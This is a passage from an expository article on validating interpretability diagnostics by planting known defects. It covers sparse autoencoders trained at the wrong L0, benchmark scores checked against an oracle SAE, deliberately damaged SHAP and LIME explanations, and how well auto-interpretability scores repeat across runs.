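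Explained variance sometimes ranks SAEs correctly. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on this benchmark with an L0 of 20, explained variance and recovery ranked them in the same order, from TopK (0.90 and 0.64) to Matryoshka (0.77 and 0.31). But *SynthSAEBench* itself reports that Matryoshka SAEs had the best recovery and poor reconstruction. The two papers used different training settings and different recovery measures, so it's hard to say which difference caused the disagreement.

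### Training at the wrong L0

In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, the SAEs had the correct L0. Nobody knows the correct value for a real model, and researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice that trades sparsity against reconstruction. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) planted a defect by changing L0. Their data had 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 active at once and random correlations between them. BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 11 learned every feature exactly. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of several features. At 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures.

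They also built an SAE by hand from the true features and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE, whose latents were incorrect. The wrong dictionary would therefore look better on a plot of reconstruction against sparsity.

Mixing helps because one latent can partly do the work of two. Suppose features A and B are perpendicular and have strength 1. A tenth of tokens have A alone, a tenth have B alone, a tenth have both, and the rest have neither. The SAE may use only one latent per token. With the correct dictionary, it misses one feature whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.1. If the latent for A tilts towards B by an angle $\theta$, the error becomes

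$$0.1\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1-\sin 2\theta).$$

The first term is the new error on tokens with A alone, and the second is the reduced error on tokens with both. For a small tilt, the first term grows with $\theta^2$ and the reduction in the second grows with $\theta$, so some tilt always helps. The best angle is about 32 degrees, which cuts the error to 0.038 and lowers the latent's cosine with A to 0.85.

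Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this result: when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the reconstruction error. They confirmed it by starting an SAE from the correct dictionary in a model with a true L0 of 2 and training it at 1.8. The latents drifted away from the features. If a latent's feature was correlated with another, the latent mixed in some of that other feature, with a negative sign when the correlation was negative. Where the correct L0 was 11, SAEs that started at 2 and moved gradually to 11 never fully recovered from the damage, whereas those that started at 20 did.

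Mixing makes latents more alike, so the paper proposes using the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions as a diagnostic. In the synthetic data it was lowest at the true L0. On Llama 3.2 1B it had a clear minimum, but on one layer of Gemma 2 2B it was nearly flat over a wide range. In both models it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, close to where sparse probing worked best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it mainly for ruling out an L0 that is too low, and they infer that most public SAEs have this fault.

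A single value of this diagnostic means little, because random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions already average about 0.017 and real concepts may not be perpendicular. Seeing where the value rises requires a series of SAEs with different L0 values.

### Scoring a perfect tool

A planted-defect test should also include a tool with no defect. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the *SynthSAEBench* data and added an "oracle" SAE, whose latents were the 4,096 most frequent features with exactly the right strengths. The oracle should rank first on any quality score.

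Spurious correlation removal (SCR) did not reliably track feature recovery. This benchmark trains a classifier on data in which two concepts always occur together, removes the latents most associated with one of them, and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears. At its standard setting, SCR ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When it removed 500 latents, its correlation with feature recovery was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score lower. The correlation at the standard setting also changed with the nuisance conditions, ranging from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the synthetic data.

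A related benchmark, targeted probe perturbation, had a correlation of −0.03 with recovery at its standard setting. It correlated more strongly with quality on tasks about features the SAEs lacked the capacity to learn, even though a sound score should show no relationship there.

Sparse probing did better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks that involved learnable features, but it saturated. When the probe could use 16 latents, accuracy at detecting a single feature was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, although their recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A diagnostic that responds to large defects may therefore still fail to distinguish between good tools.

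### Damaging an explanation on purpose

Researchers can apply the same test to explanations of a model's predictions. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) studied models that make predictions from tables of data. They expressed each explanation as one curve per input, showing how the prediction rises or falls with that input's value. To score an explanation, they added up the curves' values for each new case and measured how well the sums reproduced the model's predictions. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

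They damaged the explanations in three ways. First, they shuffled each curve's values, so that effects of −1, 0 and 1 for low, medium and high inputs might become 1, −1 and 0. This keeps the size of every effect but attaches it to the wrong input value. Second, they replaced the curves with noise of the same size. Third, they added noise in increasing amounts.

Across 13 datasets, shuffling lowered the score for SHAP, which divides each prediction among its inputs, from 0.80 to −0.42. The score for LIME, which fits a simple model around each case, fell from 0.54 to −0.22. An unrelated prediction scores minus the ratio of its variance to the model's, and LIME's curves were flatter, so its smaller fall doesn't mean that its explanations contained less information. With graded noise, all the methods' scores fell steadily and crossed zero when the noise was between one and two times the size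 of the curves.

Selbæk and Hammer then asked how often six metrics preferred the intact explanation to a damaged one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Metric | Noise half the curve's size | Noise twice the curve's size | Shuffled curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Their own score | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Infidelity | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
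| Sparseness | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Complexity | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

Infidelity detected noise but usually scored the shuffled explanation better than the original. The paper attributes this to the metric's dependence on the sizes of the effects, which shuffling preserves. A test that used only noise would have passed it. Sparseness and complexity measure how much an explanation concentrates on a few inputs, and noise tends to increase concentration. They may measure this well, but a better score is not evidence that the explanation is more accurate.

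The paper also describes a scoring method that could never detect errors in how SHAP values are divided among features. SHAP values for a case always add up to the model's prediction minus the average prediction. If a researcher predicts new cases by averaging these totals over nearby cases, the predictions depend only on the totals, so fabricated SHAP values with the same totals would get exactly the same score.

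These tests are limited because random damage is fairly easy to detect. Real explanations may fail in smoother ways, for instance by crediting one input with the effect of another that is correlated with it. A metric that detects random damage could miss this kind of error.

### When readings don't repeat

A planted defect is visible only if it changes the reading by more than the reading varies without it. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured this variation for auto-interpretability scores in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They scored about 250 latents per experiment for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one part of the procedure at a time.

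They summarised repeatability with the intraclass correlation,

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where the first variance is between latents and the second is between repeated scores of the same latent. Values above 0.75 count as good and values below 0.5 as poor. Estimates slightly below zero mean that there was no detectable agreement.

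The four scores differ in how a language model tests a latent's description. In simulation, the model predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token. In detection, it picks out the passages that activate the latent. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. Purity measures whether the latent's strongest activations fit the description. The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second.

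| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

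A low ICC can be an artifact of the sample, because latents that are all about equally interpretable can make even a precise score look unreliable. If repeated scores of a latent have a standard deviation of 0.05, the ICC is 0.90 when the latents' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, but 0.26 when their standard deviation is 0.03.

That doesn't explain the simulation results. Those scores repeated well when only the wording changed, so they must have differed considerably between latents on a fixed set of passages. The differences vanished with new passages from the same source, which suggests that they came from the passages rather than the latents. Disagreement between sources is harder to interpret, because a latent may really work better on one kind of text. But agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections.

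Average scores were steadier than scores for individual latents. Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four text sources, though its mean simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71. Chanin likewise found that an SAE's average score varied by only about 0.5% between random seeds. Averaging over 250 latents cuts independent scatter by a factor of about 16. The averages can therefore be used to compare SAEs on the same text. A list of the ten "most interpretable" latents is not usable, because for simulation, detection and purity, such lists overlapped across draws about as much as random lists would, or less.

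van der Ben and colleagues also found that the choice of SAE design explained less of the variance than these procedural choices did. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 59% and the design for less than 7%. This is a serious problem for comparisons between papers that used different text. It matters less within a paper that scores every SAE on the same passages and averages over many latents.

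A planted-defect test should score a latent before and after the damage on the same passages, then repeat the comparison on fresh passages.

### From synthetic data to a real model

Real activations may lack the structure of synthetic ones, or have structure that nobody thought to include. *SynthSAEBench* acknowledges this. It assumes that features are linear directions, and nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they correlate. The paper argues that passing its benchmark is still a minimum requirement, because an SAE that fails when its own assumptions hold is unlikely to succeed when they don't.

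The argument is reasonable for failures that have a known cause. An L0 limit rewards mixing whenever features are correlated and the limit is too low, and both conditions can easily hold in a real model. The argument is less convincing when the only evidence is a score. Korznikov and colleagues' results don't fully support their claim that more realistic data would only make recovery harder. Moving from uniform to long-tailed frequencies lowered TopK's recovery from 99.9% to 43%, but raised BatchTopK's from almost nothing to at least 7%. Passing a synthetic test proves less than failing one, since the real model may contain a nuisance that the synthetic data left out.

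A researcher can test a diagnostic on real activations by damaging a real SAE, for example by multiplying all its strengths by 0.9, or by turning each decoder direction towards a neighbouring one by 10, 20 and 30 degrees. This doesn't require knowing the true features, because the test compares the SAE with its damaged copies. But turning the directions also worsens reconstruction, so the test needs a second series of copies with the same loss of explained variance and no mixing, for example with random error added to the reconstructions. A diagnostic that gives the same scores on both series is measuring reconstruction. This design can show that a diagnostic responds to a defect, but it can't establish the null, meaning the score for an SAE with no defect, because the original SAE has unknown faults.

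The alternative is to plant a feature in the model. A researcher could add a chosen direction to the activations on chosen tokens, train an SAE on the result, and check whether the diagnostic reflects how well the SAE recovered that direction. Adding a direction doesn't guarantee that later layers will use it, so a diagnostic based on the model's output needs a feature the model has learned through training. The narrowly fine-tuned models that Kassem and colleagues used come close to this, but the researchers know the new behaviour and not the exact direction behind it. *SynthSAEBench* also mentions InterpBench, a set of partly synthetic transformers for testing circuit-finding methods, though these aren't directly suitable for SAEs.

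The planted feature should also vary in frequency. In the long-tailed experiment, three of the four SAE designs found few features that were active on fewer than about 3% of activations, so a feature planted on one token in ten would make the test too easy.
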